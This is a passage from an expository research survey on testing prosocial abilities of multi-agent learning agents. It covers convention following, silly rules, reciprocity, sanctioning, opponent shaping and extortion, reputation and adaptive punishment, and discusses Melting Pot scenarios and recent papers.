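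Conventions are harder to distinguish from habits. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues that even a single individual can have conventions, because some of its choices are arbitrary solutions to coordination problems. For example, someone who always puts their keys in the same bowl is coordinating with their future self. But such a habit doesn't show how an agent responds to others, so a test of prosocial ability has to check whether the agent changes its behavior when others change theirs.

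Imitation fails whenever a convention gives people different roles. If a phone call drops and both people ring back, they get a busy signal, but if both wait, they stay disconnected. They can solve this by having the original caller ring back, but an agent that copied its partner would never get through. Copying can also create a shared pattern that nobody benefits from joining. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* discusses female fruit flies that saw which males others mated with and then preferred males of the same colour. This preference spread and became a local tradition, although nothing suggests that a fly benefited from choosing as its neighbours did.

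### When agents prefer different conventions

Suppose two friends want to have dinner together but can't contact each other. One prefers Luigi's and the other prefers Fabio's. Each gets 2 for meeting at their favourite, 1 for meeting at the other restaurant and 0 for eating alone. Always meeting at Luigi's and always meeting at Fabio's are both stable conventions. The game has a third equilibrium, in which each friend goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. They then meet only 4/9 of the time and get 2/3 each on average. Either convention would be better for both friends, but each has a reason to hold out for their favourite restaurant.

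If both friends can see the same coin toss, they can go to Luigi's on heads and Fabio's on tails. Each then gets an average payoff of 1.5, and neither gains by ignoring the coin. This solution is fair, but it requires a shared signal and players who can change what they do when the signal changes.

Allelopathic Harvest has the same conflict on a larger scale. In the Melting Pot version, a colour that fills a share *x* of the field yields berries in proportion to $x^2$, because a more common colour has more plants and each of them ripens faster. Suppose all the plants are red or green and the players eat whatever ripens, in equal shares. A player who gets 2 for a red berry and 1 for a green one then earns in proportion to

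$$2x^2 + (1-x)^2,$$

where *x* is the share of red plants. The table shows earnings on a scale where 1 is what a player gets in a field entirely of the colour it likes less.

| Share of red plants | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player who prefers red | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.42 | 2.00 |
| Player who prefers green | 2.00 | 1.42 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

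In an all-green field, even a player who prefers red loses by planting it. Turning a sixth of the field red lowers that player's earnings from 1 to 0.75, and earnings return to 1 only when two-thirds of the field is red. All-green and all-red fields are therefore both self-sustaining. When between one-third and two-thirds of the field is red, however, each side gains by planting more of its own colour, so players can easily get stuck undoing each other's work in a field that is bad for everyone.

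Köster and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose one player can replant at most a share *d* of a single-coloured field, and values its own colour *t* times as much as the dominant one. If *F*(*x*) is the growth of a colour that fills a share *x* of the field, the player has no reason to replant as long as

$$t < \frac{F(1) - F(1-d)}{F(d)}.$$

With growth proportional to $x^2$, the right-hand side is 2/*d* − 1. Even if planting took no time, a player able to replant a tenth of the field would benefit from doing so only if it valued its own colour more than 19 times as much.

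### Conventions without planning

In October 2020, Köster and colleagues used a larger version of this game to test whether conventions can arise from habit alone. Their agents were model-free learners, which gradually update stored estimates of how well actions have worked. A model-based learner can instead use its knowledge of the world to plan, so it can adapt as soon as circumstances change. The paper illustrates the difference with David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, who can find a common rhythm by trial and error but have to find a new one the same way if the wind changes.

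The 24 agents, each with its own neural network, shared a field of 685 plants in five colours. Berries gave the same rewards as in the Melting Pot version. Episodes lasted 8,000 steps, and agents could use a beam to remove each other for 200 steps. Each agent took on the colour it had last planted, so the others could see which colour it supported. The researchers varied the starting field and the agents' preferences.

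| Field at the start of each episode | Tastes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| All yellow | All prefer yellow | Highest rewards |
| All yellow | Four equal groups with different favourites | Agents left the field yellow and ate as many berries as possible |
| Five colours in equal numbers | All prefer the same colour | Lower rewards, because planting stopped too early |
| Five colours in equal numbers | Four equal groups with different favourites | Lowest rewards, with groups competing to replant the field |

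The third row shows a free-rider problem. The agents stopped planting the leading colour once it filled about 58% of the field, although everyone would have gained from more of it. They stopped because each agent did better by harvesting while others planted.

The fourth row adds a start-up problem, because planting a colour is probably wasted effort when few others support it. The team varied the size of the largest group and found that its members hardly contributed when it was below a certain size. Above that size, some populations reached high returns and others still failed. In a Schelling diagram, the start-up problem appears as fear, the incentive not to contribute when few others do. Agents also face greed, the incentive to leave the work to others once many contribute.

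In longer training runs, some agents learned to plant a colour they did not prefer. The groups had 11, 5, 4 and 4 members, and the largest preferred red. Each group first planted its preferred colour. The blue group later switched to red, followed by the yellow group. Total planting fell, which suggests that agents were overwriting each other's work less often.

To measure how far a group follows a convention, Köster and colleagues compare the actual mix of colours with the mix they would expect if every agent planted only its favourite. For this population, the expected shares are 11/24, 5/24, 4/24 and 4/24, with none of the fifth colour. The further the actual shares are from these, the more conventional the group. This measures the group rather than its members. If the red group did all the planting and the other 13 agents only ate, the field could turn completely red without any agent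 planting against its taste. Each group's planting record is better evidence that the blue and yellow groups gave way.

In other experiments with four equal groups, agents settled on whichever colour the researchers made brightest, probably because bright berries had a stronger effect on the neural networks. A small group with a very strong colour preference could also shift the field towards that colour. Agents agreed more on a colour when the beam was disabled, so this convention did not depend on punishment.

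Köster and colleagues also tested whether agents could change conventions from one episode to the next. They trained 12 networks, of which five preferred red, three blue, two green and two yellow. They filled the 24 places in each episode by drawing at random from these networks, so the largest group varied. The agents did not learn to adapt within an episode to whoever was present.

The incentive to learn this was fairly weak, however. With these proportions, red would be the largest or joint-largest group in roughly four out of five episodes, so a fixed habit of supporting red would usually have worked. The result shows that these agents didn't learn to switch quickly, but it doesn't show that model-free agents can't learn to. Still, a population can form a convention even if none of its members can join a different one, so a test with unfamiliar groups is necessary.

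### An arbitrary rule that helps agents learn a useful one

Some norms seem to have no purpose, such as rules about which colour to wear to a funeral. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) calls these "silly rules" and shows in a formal model that groups with more of them achieve higher payoffs if the rules don't directly reduce payoffs. Silly rules give members more chances to see whether the group enforces its rules.

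*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) tested for a similar effect in agents that learn from scratch. Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, collected berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 berry colours was poisonous. A hundred steps after eating a poisonous berry, an agent started earning only 1 point per berry, and the delay made it hard to learn which colour was responsible.

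Agents could also fire a punishing beam, which took 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. One condition had no taboo, another made only the poisonous berry taboo, and the third made both the poisonous berry and one harmless berry taboo. In the two conditions with a taboo, eating a taboo berry left a mark that only the other agents could see. Hitting a marked agent gave the shooter 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and removed the mark.

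The agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo, and they learned in stages. They first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then got better at hitting marked ones. Only then did they begin to avoid taboo berries, because an agent has no reason to obey a rule until others have learned to enforce it.

The extra taboo made agents better at avoiding poison throughout training. Later in training, agents with two taboos also ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one, although twice as many colours were taboo. Some populations with one taboo relapsed into punishing unmarked agents, but none with two taboos did.

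The effect on total reward was less consistent. Each justified punishment lowers the group's total by 20 points, because the target loses 35 and the shooter gains 15. An agent loses 3 points on every berry it eats while poisoned, so a punishment produces a net gain only if it prevents at least seven such losses. When the researchers divided training into ten periods, groups with the silly rule earned significantly more in the third and fourth (p = 0.0005 and 0.003), and both differences remained significant after correction for ten comparisons. By the end of training, the advantage had disappeared.

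Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, attributed the effect to practice at enforcement. Spotting and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whatever the rule, so practice with one rule helps with another. Agents must learn compliance separately for each rule, because they have to recognise the particular berry to avoid. The paper reports that adding the silly rule improved overall returns, but the earlier results suggest that the size of the benefit depends on when one measures it.

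In these experiments, the environment supplied the rules, the marks and the reward for punishing. The results are therefore evidence about learning norms, but they don't show how norms emerge or whether agents would enforce them if punishing reduced their own reward. The taboo on the harmless berry is as arbitrary as a convention, but agents follow it only because of the threat of punishment. If the others stopped punishing, an agent would gain 4 points by eating the berry. The next section returns to the skill of sanctioning.

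### Separating following from luck

A test of convention following needs at least two groups with different conventions, but the average score across them may not show whether an agent adapts. Suppose an agent that always plants red scores 0.9 among red planters and 0.2 among green planters, while an agent that adapts to either group scores 0.55 in both. Both agents average 0.55. With three red scenarios and one green, the agent that never adapts would average 0.725, while the adaptive agent would still average 0.55.

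Comparing the two scenarios identifies the agent that always plants red, but the other agent's equal scores don't show that it follows conventions. An agent that only eats could also score 0.55 in both, because it benefits from whichever colour the others plant. The researcher therefore has to record what the agents plant as well as their scores.

| Agent | Score among red planters | Score among green planters | Share of its plantings that are red, among red planters | The same share, among green planters |
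|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always plants red | 0.9 | 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Adapts | 0.55 | 0.55 | 90% | 10% |
| Only eats | 0.55 | 0.55 | Plants nothing | Plants nothing |

A simple measure is the share of the agent's plantings that are red when it is among red planters, minus the same share when it is among green planters. This difference is 0 for the agent that always plants red and 0.8 for the one that adapts. Wolfe and Plotkin's measure of reciprocity also subtracts what an agent does in one social situation from what it does in another. Researchers should also report how often the agent plants, because two plantings in an episode are weak evidence of whether it follows the convention.

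The contest's red-planting and green-planting scenarios already form a pair, and one entrant was much like the agent in the example. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, the hand-written rules of the team Marlshmallows sent each agent to the nearest ripe berry. If there were none, the agent turned the nearest non-red berry red, and it zapped any green player that came within range. The team also submitted a version that preferred green. The team could therefore pick a colour in advance, but neither version could detect which colour a new group was planting and switch to it.

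The two scenarios in a pair should differ only in their convention. If the red bots plant better than the green bots, an agent's scores will differ for reasons unrelated to convention following. Normalised scores cause a similar problem, because a score of 0.55 may represent different levels of performance in the two scenarios. Raw returns from mirror-image scenarios are easier to compare. The colours should also be equally bright, because brightness strongly affected Köster and colleagues' agents.

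The experiment also needs to control for taste. An agent that gets a reward of 2 for red berries may plant red among red planters simply because it prefers red. The researcher can give each agent a taste for red in half the episodes and for green in the other half. Episodes in which the agent's taste conflicts with the group's convention are the most informative.

### Changing the convention during play

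An agent that passes the paired test may still take a long time to recognise a convention, or may look for one only at the beginning of an episode. Changing the convention halfway through tests for both. For example, the bots could plant red for the first 1,000 steps and then switch to green.

A researcher can measure how quickly an agent adjusts by counting the steps after the change until at least eight of its last ten plantings are in the new colour. An agent that takes 100 steps adjusts faster than one that takes 600, although both end up planting green. To measure how much reward the agent loses through the delay, the researcher can compare its reward after the change with what it earns when the group plants green from the start and the field begins in the same state. Some episodes should have no change, since an agent that keeps switching colours at random will sooner or later appear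 to have adjusted.

The design should also distinguish an agent that watches the other players from one that plants the most common colour in the field. Both strategies work while the convention is stable. When the bots switch from red to green, most plants stay red for a while, so an agent that watches the players will switch sooner. A researcher can also test the reverse case by recolouring the field while the bots keep planting red.

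These tests would go beyond the experiment with 12 networks, in which agents met only members of their own training population. They would also check the estimates of convention following by contest entries given in a later section. Those estimates are based on scores rather than records of what the agents planted.

### When following is the wrong choice

Some conventions are wasteful. In one of Köster and colleagues' experiments, all the agents preferred red, but every episode began with an all-yellow field. The agents didn't try very hard to establish red and didn't succeed, although an all-red field would have doubled the reward for each berry. This is partly because, with the payoffs in the earlier table, replanting lowers everyone's earnings until two-thirds of the field is red, and the planters also lose time for eating.

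A convention can also be unfair without being wasteful. In an all-green field, players who prefer red earn half as much as the others. A mixed field would be more equal but would leave both groups worse off. Alternating between all-red and all-green fields from one episode to the next would be fair and productive, like the coin toss between restaurants, but only if agents can change conventions quickly.

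Outdated norms raise a similar problem outside games. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* discusses training robots on texts that illustrate social norms, such as children's stories. Some of these norms may already be falling out of use, and a robot that can't discard them quickly may help preserve them. Such a robot would do well on a test that measures only how closely it follows the norms it learned.

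If prosocial ability means serving others as well as oneself when the situation calls for it, an agent shouldn't get credit for following a convention that harms the group or outsiders. But departing from a bad convention doesn't always help. A single agent that plants red in a yellow field makes things slightly worse for everyone, including those who prefer red. Planting red improves matters only if enough others join in, which is the start-up problem again. It therefore makes sense to measure following and departing separately, because an agent that readily joins any group may be unable to lead a group to something better.

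*When Cooperation Must Change* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied how to remove a learned convention from a team of agents. In one task, the team had to get through a narrow passage, and by convention one agent blocked or held back while another went through. The researchers first added a filter that intercepted forbidden actions during play. They then tried their own method, CARVE, which changes the agents' networks. It estimates which actions led to the convention, adjusts the network parameters that support those actions while trying to preserve other skills, and trains the team on alternatives. Finally, it searches for situations in which the old convention comes back.

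| Agents | Highest rate of the old convention in any test situation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Original team | 0.755 | 47.5 |
| With filter | 0.341 | 29.6 |
| After CARVE | 0.340 | 158.2 |

The filter and CARVE suppressed the convention about equally, but the team with the filter had a much lower return. Its networks kept outputting the old actions, and the agents got stuck near the passage. After CARVE, the return was more than three times the original team's. Some of this gain may come from the additional training rather than dropping the convention. Across five benchmarks, CARVE reduced the highest rate of the old convention by 83.3% on average, with a median loss of 5.9% in task performance.

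These results show that stopping an old pattern is much easier than replacing it with one that works, so a test of whether agents can depart from a convention should check for both. They don't show that an agent can recognise a bad convention, because the researchers chose which one to remove, or that it can persuade others with different interests to abandon one, because the teams shared a single reward.

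A test scenario could start with an all-yellow field in which every player prefers red. The bots would plant yellow until they saw, for example, three other players planting red, and then switch to red. Agents that only follow would leave the field yellow, while agents able to start a change together would eventually double everyone's reward per berry. In an otherwise identical scenario, the bots would never switch, and the tested agents would do best to try red briefly and then give up. An agent that behaved the same way in both scenarios would be either conformist (always planting yellow) or stubborn (always planting red).

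## Reciprocity, forgiveness, sanctioning and teaching

An agent that reciprocates, forgives, sanctions or teaches adjusts to a particular partner, rather than to a whole group as it does when it follows a convention. These abilities are easy to confuse because one act can express several of them. An agent that stops cleaning the river after its partner stops may be reciprocating the defection, punishing the partner or trying to change the partner's habits. The table therefore defines each ability by the factor that the agent's behaviour depends on, so a researcher can test for the ability by changing only that factor.

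| Ability | What the behaviour depends on | Partner that would reveal it | Rival explanation to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | The partner's past acts | One that cooperates or defects at random, whatever the agent does | The agent follows a habit or reacts to the state of the game |
| Forgiveness | The partner's return to cooperation | One that defects for a while and then cooperates for good | The agent always cooperates, or resumes after a fixed time |
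| Sanctioning | A violation, which the agent punishes at a cost to itself | A free rider next to an otherwise identical contributor | The agent attacks anyone, or gains by removing rivals |
| Teaching | The partner's ability to learn | A learner, and a copy of it that cannot learn | The agent treats both alike, and the learner happens to adapt |

### Excluding the rival explanations

To measure reciprocity, a researcher can compare how often an agent cooperates after its partner cooperates and after its partner defects, as Wolfe and Plotkin do. The partner should act at random, because a responsive partner can make a fixed schedule look like reciprocity. Suppose an agent cooperates for 50 rounds and then defects for 50, regardless of what its partner does. A tit-for-tat partner copies each move one round later, so the agent cooperates 96% of the time after the partner cooperates and never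 after it defects. In Clean Up, the researcher should also vary the pollution independently of the partner's cleaning, since an agent may start cleaning because the river is dirty rather than because its partner cleaned.

An agent can show forgiveness only if it first stops cooperating with a partner that defects. The test then needs two partners, one that returns to cooperation and one that keeps defecting. An agent that resumes cooperation after ten rounds with both is responding only to elapsed time. It also helps to record how often the agent cooperates before its partner resumes cooperation. Tit-for-tat never does this, so if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they keep taking turns exploiting each other and average 2 points per round instead of the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation. Generous tit-for-tat can end this cycle because it sometimes cooperates after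 a defection.

A test of sanctioning should place the free rider and the contributor equally close to the agent and have them compete for the same number of apples, so that the agent would gain equally from removing either. Firing should also carry a penalty. Agents gained by firing in both Gathering and the taboo-berry experiments, so neither tested sanctioning in this sense.

Teaching is the hardest of these abilities to test in Melting Pot, because the background agents do not learn during an episode. A submitted agent can prompt one of them to clean but can't teach it a lasting habit. Tešić and colleagues found that the scenarios labelled as demanding teaching in the 2023 contest were exactly those labelled as demanding sanctioning, so scores cannot separate the two abilities.

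### Partners that tolerate a few defections

Three of the contest's public scenarios for the Prisoner's Dilemma used bots that cooperate until other players have defected on them *k* times and defect from then on. Game theorists call such unforgiving strategies "grim". According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, *k* was 1 in one scenario, 2 in another, and between 1 and 3 in a mixed population.

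A simplified version has ten rounds against one bot, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Always cooperating earns 10 × 3 = 30. Against a bot with *k* = 1, always defecting earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, or 13 in total. Against a bot with *k* = 3, an agent can earn 3 × 4 + 7 × 3 = 33 by defecting twice early on, cooperating for seven rounds and defecting again in the last round, when it is too late for the bot to retaliate. The table shows the total payoffs of several plans, assuming the agent defects for the rest of the game once the bot defects.

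| Plan | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate, or play tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Always defect | 13 | 16 | 19 | 16 |
| Defect in the last round only | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Defect in the first and last rounds | 13 | 32 | 32 | 25.7 |
| Defect in the first two rounds and the last | 13 | 16 | 33 | 20.7 |

Each defection that the bot tolerates adds one point to the agent's score, so the best possible score is 30 + *k*. With *k* = 3, the bot earns 21 instead of 30, and the two players' total falls from 60 to 54. A high score may therefore show that the agent learned how many defections the bot tolerates, not that it reciprocates.

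A score of 30 isn't evidence of reciprocity either. These bots never defect first, so tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation produce the same ten rounds. The bots also can't test forgiveness, because they never return to cooperation. They do test whether an agent can avoid provoking a partner that retaliates. The mixed population tests this best, because a bot's behavior doesn't reveal its *k* until it has started defecting permanently. If the three values of *k* are equally likely, early defection lowers the average score, and only defection in the last round raises it.

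The real game is more complicated. Exploiting a cooperator earns a reward of 5, so the same three defections would earn 36. Eight players share the map, and an agent must collect items and find a partner before each interaction, so a slow agent has fewer interactions. Cooperation is a matter of degree, so the bot needs a threshold for what counts as a defection. An agent that can't tell which interaction will be its last can't time a final defection as precisely. Once provoked, the bot defects in all future interactions, which also hurts players who never defected on it.

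One team, rookie, nevertheless reached the conclusion that the table supports, writing that the *k*-strikes bots encouraged it to defect. It wanted its agents to cooperate with each other, but to cooperate only weakly with everyone else, or even defect. The agents that got Clean Up's reciprocating bots to do the cleaning had found a similar weakness in those bots.

### Shaping how a partner learns

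An ordinary learner improves its policy as if its partner's policy were fixed. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* introduced LOLA, a method that takes the partner's next learning step into account. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters of the two policies, $V_1$ and $V_2$ the players' expected returns, and $\alpha$ the partner's learning rate. A LOLA agent adjusts $\theta_1$ to increase

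$$V_1\bigl(\theta_1,\ \theta_2 + \alpha \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)\bigr).$$

The added term is the partner's next learning step. This step depends on $\theta_1$, so the agent can influence what the partner learns by changing its own behaviour. Researchers call this opponent shaping.

Shaping can lead to reciprocity. As Wolfe and Plotkin's formula showed, a selfish learner gains by cooperating more only if its partner is reciprocal enough, so an agent that anticipates this can make its partner more cooperative by becoming more reciprocal. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that independently trained agents kept defecting in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, while LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, which surprised their creators.

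LOLA requires the partner's parameters, payoffs and learning rule, which real partners rarely disclose. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how later methods reduced this requirement. POLA can replace the partner's parameters with a model fitted to its actions. LOQA and Advantage Alignment use estimates of the partner's expected reward. M-FOS treats the whole learning process as a longer game in which each move is the choice of a new policy. In simple games, M-FOS observes both players' policies, but in the Coin Game, where players on a grid can collect coins at each other's expense, it observes only the game and both players' rewards.

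Once trained, Lee and colleagues' own method, DUOS, needs only the agent's experience. After each match, a network takes in how often each combination of moves occurred, how the opponent responded to each and how much reward the agent received. It outputs changes to the agent's probabilities of cooperating. The team trained this network to maximise the agent's average return over 100 matches against copies of itself, simple learners, and opponents that nearly always cooperated or nearly always defected. In later rounds, they added opponents trained to exploit the method.

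DUOS came first in a tournament across five games, both on average score and against copies of itself. The result with copies is weaker evidence of reciprocity than it looks, because the researchers had rewarded mutual cooperation directly. In training matches between copies, which made up 40% of the initial training, they credited both players with the average of their returns.

### When shaping becomes extortion

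An agent that can steer its partner's learning may steer the partner into being exploited. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described a family of such strategies, called extortion strategies. The following strategy is one of them when the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0.

| Previous round | Extorter's probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 0.3 |
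| Only the partner cooperated | 0.5 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If the partner always defects, both players end up with 1 point per round. If it always cooperates, it gets 2.14 and the extorter gets 3.29. The partner therefore learns to cooperate, although it earns less than the 3 points it would get from mutual cooperation. Whatever the partner does, the extorter's gain over mutual defection is twice as large as the partner's.

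The extorter would pass a simple test of reciprocity. Whatever its own last move was, its probability of cooperating is 0.5 higher after the partner cooperates than after the partner defects, well above the 0.33 needed to make cooperation worthwhile for the partner. The test should therefore also include a partner that always cooperates. Tit-for-tat always cooperates with such a partner, whereas this extorter defects in 29% of rounds.

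Shapers built on language models have gone further. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a shaper averaged 3.96 points per step while its opponent averaged 0.1, less than mutual defection would have given it. The shaper scored higher than tit-for-tat or Press and Dyson's kind of extortion could have. An agent that is skilled at influencing how others learn can therefore use that skill to help or exploit them, and the effect on its partner's return shows which it is doing.

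### Reciprocity from varied partners

Two agents that can both extort may push each other into cooperating. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that this can happen without a special shaping method. Their agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma for 100 rounds per episode. In half of the episodes the partner was another learning agent, and in the other half it followed a fixed strategy with randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating. The agents had to infer from the moves so far which kind of partner they had.

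Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other under either of two learning algorithms. They ended up defecting when the researchers left out the fixed strategies, and also when the agents were told who their partner was. The second result suggests that having to work out the partner's strategy was essential for cooperation.

Weis and colleagues then reproduced the process in stages:

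1. Agents trained only against fixed strategies learned to identify a partner's strategy and find the best response within an episode.
2. A new agent, trained against one of these adaptive agents, learned to extort it. An agent that adapts to whatever its partner does will also adapt to unfair terms.
3. Two extorters trained against each other became more cooperative, first within episodes and then across them, because each was pressing the other to cooperate.

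This is good evidence that variety among partners can produce cooperation between selfish learners, at least in this game. The experiment used ten random seeds, but only two players and two possible moves. The result is no reason to expect agents to be kind to everyone, because the first stage trains them to find best responses, and the best response to a partner who always cooperates is to defect.

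### A reciprocator as a teacher

In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) built an agent that gets another learner to cooperate. The agent estimates the long-run value of each combination of moves for itself, then estimates the partner's values by swapping the two roles. It also uses a model of the partner to predict how the partner will respond to each move. From these estimates and predictions, it learns two policies, one that also tries to raise the partner's value and one that tries to lower it.

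The agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of how far the partner's moves fall short of what it expects from a cooperator. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total and cooperates again.

With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, two learners using PPO (a standard policy gradient method) ended up defecting and earned 2 points between them. When a PPO learner played with the switching agent, the pair earned 5.99 of a possible 6. The threat of defection was necessary, since a PPO learner paired with an agent that used only the cooperative policy earned 3.7 while the cooperator earned 0.7.

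The PPO learner did learn to cooperate, so the switching agent had the effect of a teacher. But the switching agent's behaviour doesn't depend on whether its partner can learn. It would alternate between cooperation and punishment indefinitely, even with a partner that always defects. It returns to cooperation on a timer, so this isn't forgiveness as defined here. A researcher could test whether the learned cooperation lasts by giving the trained learner a new partner.

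The method helped less in CleanUp-Lite, the small two-player version of Clean Up. The PPO learner cleaned more dirt with the switching agent than with another PPO learner (189 units versus 160). But the pair's total reward was highest with the purely cooperative agent, at 18, compared with 16 for the switching agent and 14 for two PPO learners. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Morri and colleagues suggest that punishment is less useful when the main difficulty is coordinating the work.

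### Reputation that agents learn

In a large group, an agent may meet a partner too rarely to repay it directly. Indirect reciprocity solves this by making help depend on how the partner has treated others. Earlier learning agents usually had a built-in rule for judging reputations, which Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

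In COOPER, each agent keeps a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent. Before a game, one neural network combines the agent's scores with those passed on by its neighbours in a social network. The agent uses the combined scores to choose its move. After the game, another neural network updates the partner's score using the pair's last two meetings. All the neural networks learn only from the game's rewards, with no built-in rule that a high score should mean a good reputation.

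The main test was a donation game in which the giver loses 0.3 and the receiver gains 0.5. First, one COOPER agent played with scripted agents that defected unless their partner's reputation was above 0.5. It cooperated often enough to earn their cooperation. When it occupied a well-connected position, the scripted agents also began to cooperate with each other. In a mixed group, it exploited unconditional cooperators by cooperating slightly less with them, but held back from exploiting them more because other agents would find out.

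When ten COOPER agents learned together in a network with a few well-connected members, they cooperated 72.6% of the time. The rate fell to 39.8% with 30 agents and 33.6% with 60, perhaps because gossip took longer to spread. When agents could misreport reputations, a group of ten cooperated only 47% of the time. Cooperation did not emerge without the network that learns from direct meetings.

However, agents can cooperate often without repaying cooperation. In groups where everyone was connected, they tended to defect on partners they had cooperated with last time, and to cooperate with those they had defected on. Song and colleagues summarise what the agents learned in simplified rules. An agent lowers its partner's score by 1 when it cooperates, and raises the score by 1 when it defects. If the scores start at zero, two such agents first cooperate and get 0.2 each, then defect and get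 nothing, and keep alternating.

Song and colleagues call this pattern a Nash equilibrium because an agent that defects once gets 0.5 but loses 0.3 in the next round, so it ends up no better off. But under the simplified rules, each agent's next move depends only on its own last move. A partner that always defects would alternate between getting 0.5 and 0, averaging 0.25 per round, compared with 0.1 for one that follows the pattern. The rules therefore describe neither reciprocity nor a stable equilibrium. COOPER's response to scripted partners is better evidence of social ability than its cooperation with copies of itself.

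### Punishment that adapts

Punishing a free rider is itself a social dilemma, because the punisher gives up reward and everyone benefits. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a formula to decide when an agent punishes.

The APC method first trains each agent to predict which actions by a partner would hurt it most. Harmful actions count as defections, and more harmful ones receive larger fines. The agent starts by punishing defections with probability 1. It divides the game into periods, checks whether the partner's defections have decreased, and lowers the probability if they haven't. For example, if punishment failed in four of ten periods, the probability falls to 0.6.

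In a public goods game, each of five players can put 1 point into a pot, which is tripled and shared equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of their own point, losing 0.4. If the other four players each fine a free rider δ, contributing changes a player's payoff by 4δ − 0.4 compared with keeping the point, so contributing is better when δ is above 0.1. In the experiments, full cooperation required a slightly larger fine. A fine of 0.2 worked only if the punisher lost no more than 0.4 by punishing, while fines of 0.3 or more worked for every punisher's loss tested, up to 1.4.

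The team also tested APC in four games played on maps. The table gives the group's total reward, before subtracting fines and the reward agents give up to punish others.

| Version | Coin Game | Clearing snow | Stag hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APC | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| Untrained predictor of harm | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 |
| Probability of punishment fixed at 1 | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |

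Punishing the right actions had a very large effect in these groups. Adapting the probability of punishment made almost no difference, because agents soon stopped defecting and there was little left to punish. It did matter against scripted partners that always defected, where APC punished less and less while the fixed-probability version kept giving up reward to punish them. Of the methods described here, APC comes closest to the definition of teaching, because its effort depends on whether the partner responds.

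APC shows that well-aimed punishment can sustain cooperation, but not that agents learn to punish when doing so lowers their own reward, because the formula determines whether they punish. Most of the methods it outperformed had to learn whether punishing was worthwhile. APC also defines defection by harm to the punisher, which isn't always a violation. A player who harvests its fair share may leave less for the others, and an agent that fined it would be protecting its own interests rather than enforcing a norm.

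### Comparing a population with people

The tests so far concern individual agents or pairs. In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) propose judging a whole population by whether it contains conditional cooperators, free riders and punishers in proportions similar to those among people. They argue that language models imitate descriptions of cooperation without having anything at stake. They expect a human-like mix only from agents trained in games where choices have lasting consequences, and suggest Melting Pot for such training.

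In a 2001 experiment by Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, participants in a public goods game stated how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. Downes and colleagues report that 50% were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others did, and 30% were free riders. Another 14% gave more as others' contributions rose to a certain point, then gave less, and 6% fitted none of these patterns. A researcher could measure how a reinforcement learning agent responds to others' contributions by placing it in groups of scripted players that contribute at different levels.

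In a pilot with 540 agents from three families of language models, none was a free rider. When the agents' rewards had no lasting consequences, 92% to 100% of the agents in each family were of one cooperative type. But Downes and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot contained no real dilemma. The agents drew on a shared stock, yet each received whatever it requested, so one agent's restraint didn't help the others. The pilot shows how uniform the models' answers were, but not whether they would free-ride when it benefited them.

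The proposal has other problems:

- The human proportions come from one game and may not carry over to others. Downes and colleagues partly concede this and fall back on the weaker claim that human groups consistently include an uncooperative minority.
- The 2001 figures contain no category for punishers, so there is no human proportion for a population to match.
- Small populations make the comparison unreliable. If 30% of the agents that a method produces are free riders, a random sample of eight will contain none about 6% of the time.
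- A developer could reach the target by scripting half of the agents to cooperate conditionally and 30% to free-ride, without any of them having learned anything.

The most serious objection is that people are not a standard of prosocial behaviour. The pilot measured the distance between two populations as half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares of each type. A population of only conditional cooperators would be at a distance of 0.5 from the human one, while a population of half conditional cooperators and half free riders would be at only 0.2 and so would look better. This makes sense for simulating human society, which is the aim of Downes and colleagues. For measuring prosocial ability, the individual schedules are more useful than the target proportions, because they show directly how much each agent's cooperation depends on what others do.

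## Willingness to benefit others

An agent that contributes more when others do may give no weight to their rewards, because it may contribute only to get something in return. To study willingness separately from ability, researchers either make an agent's reward depend partly on others' rewards and see what it learns, or observe an agent and estimate what concern for others would explain its behaviour.

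### Writing concern into the reward

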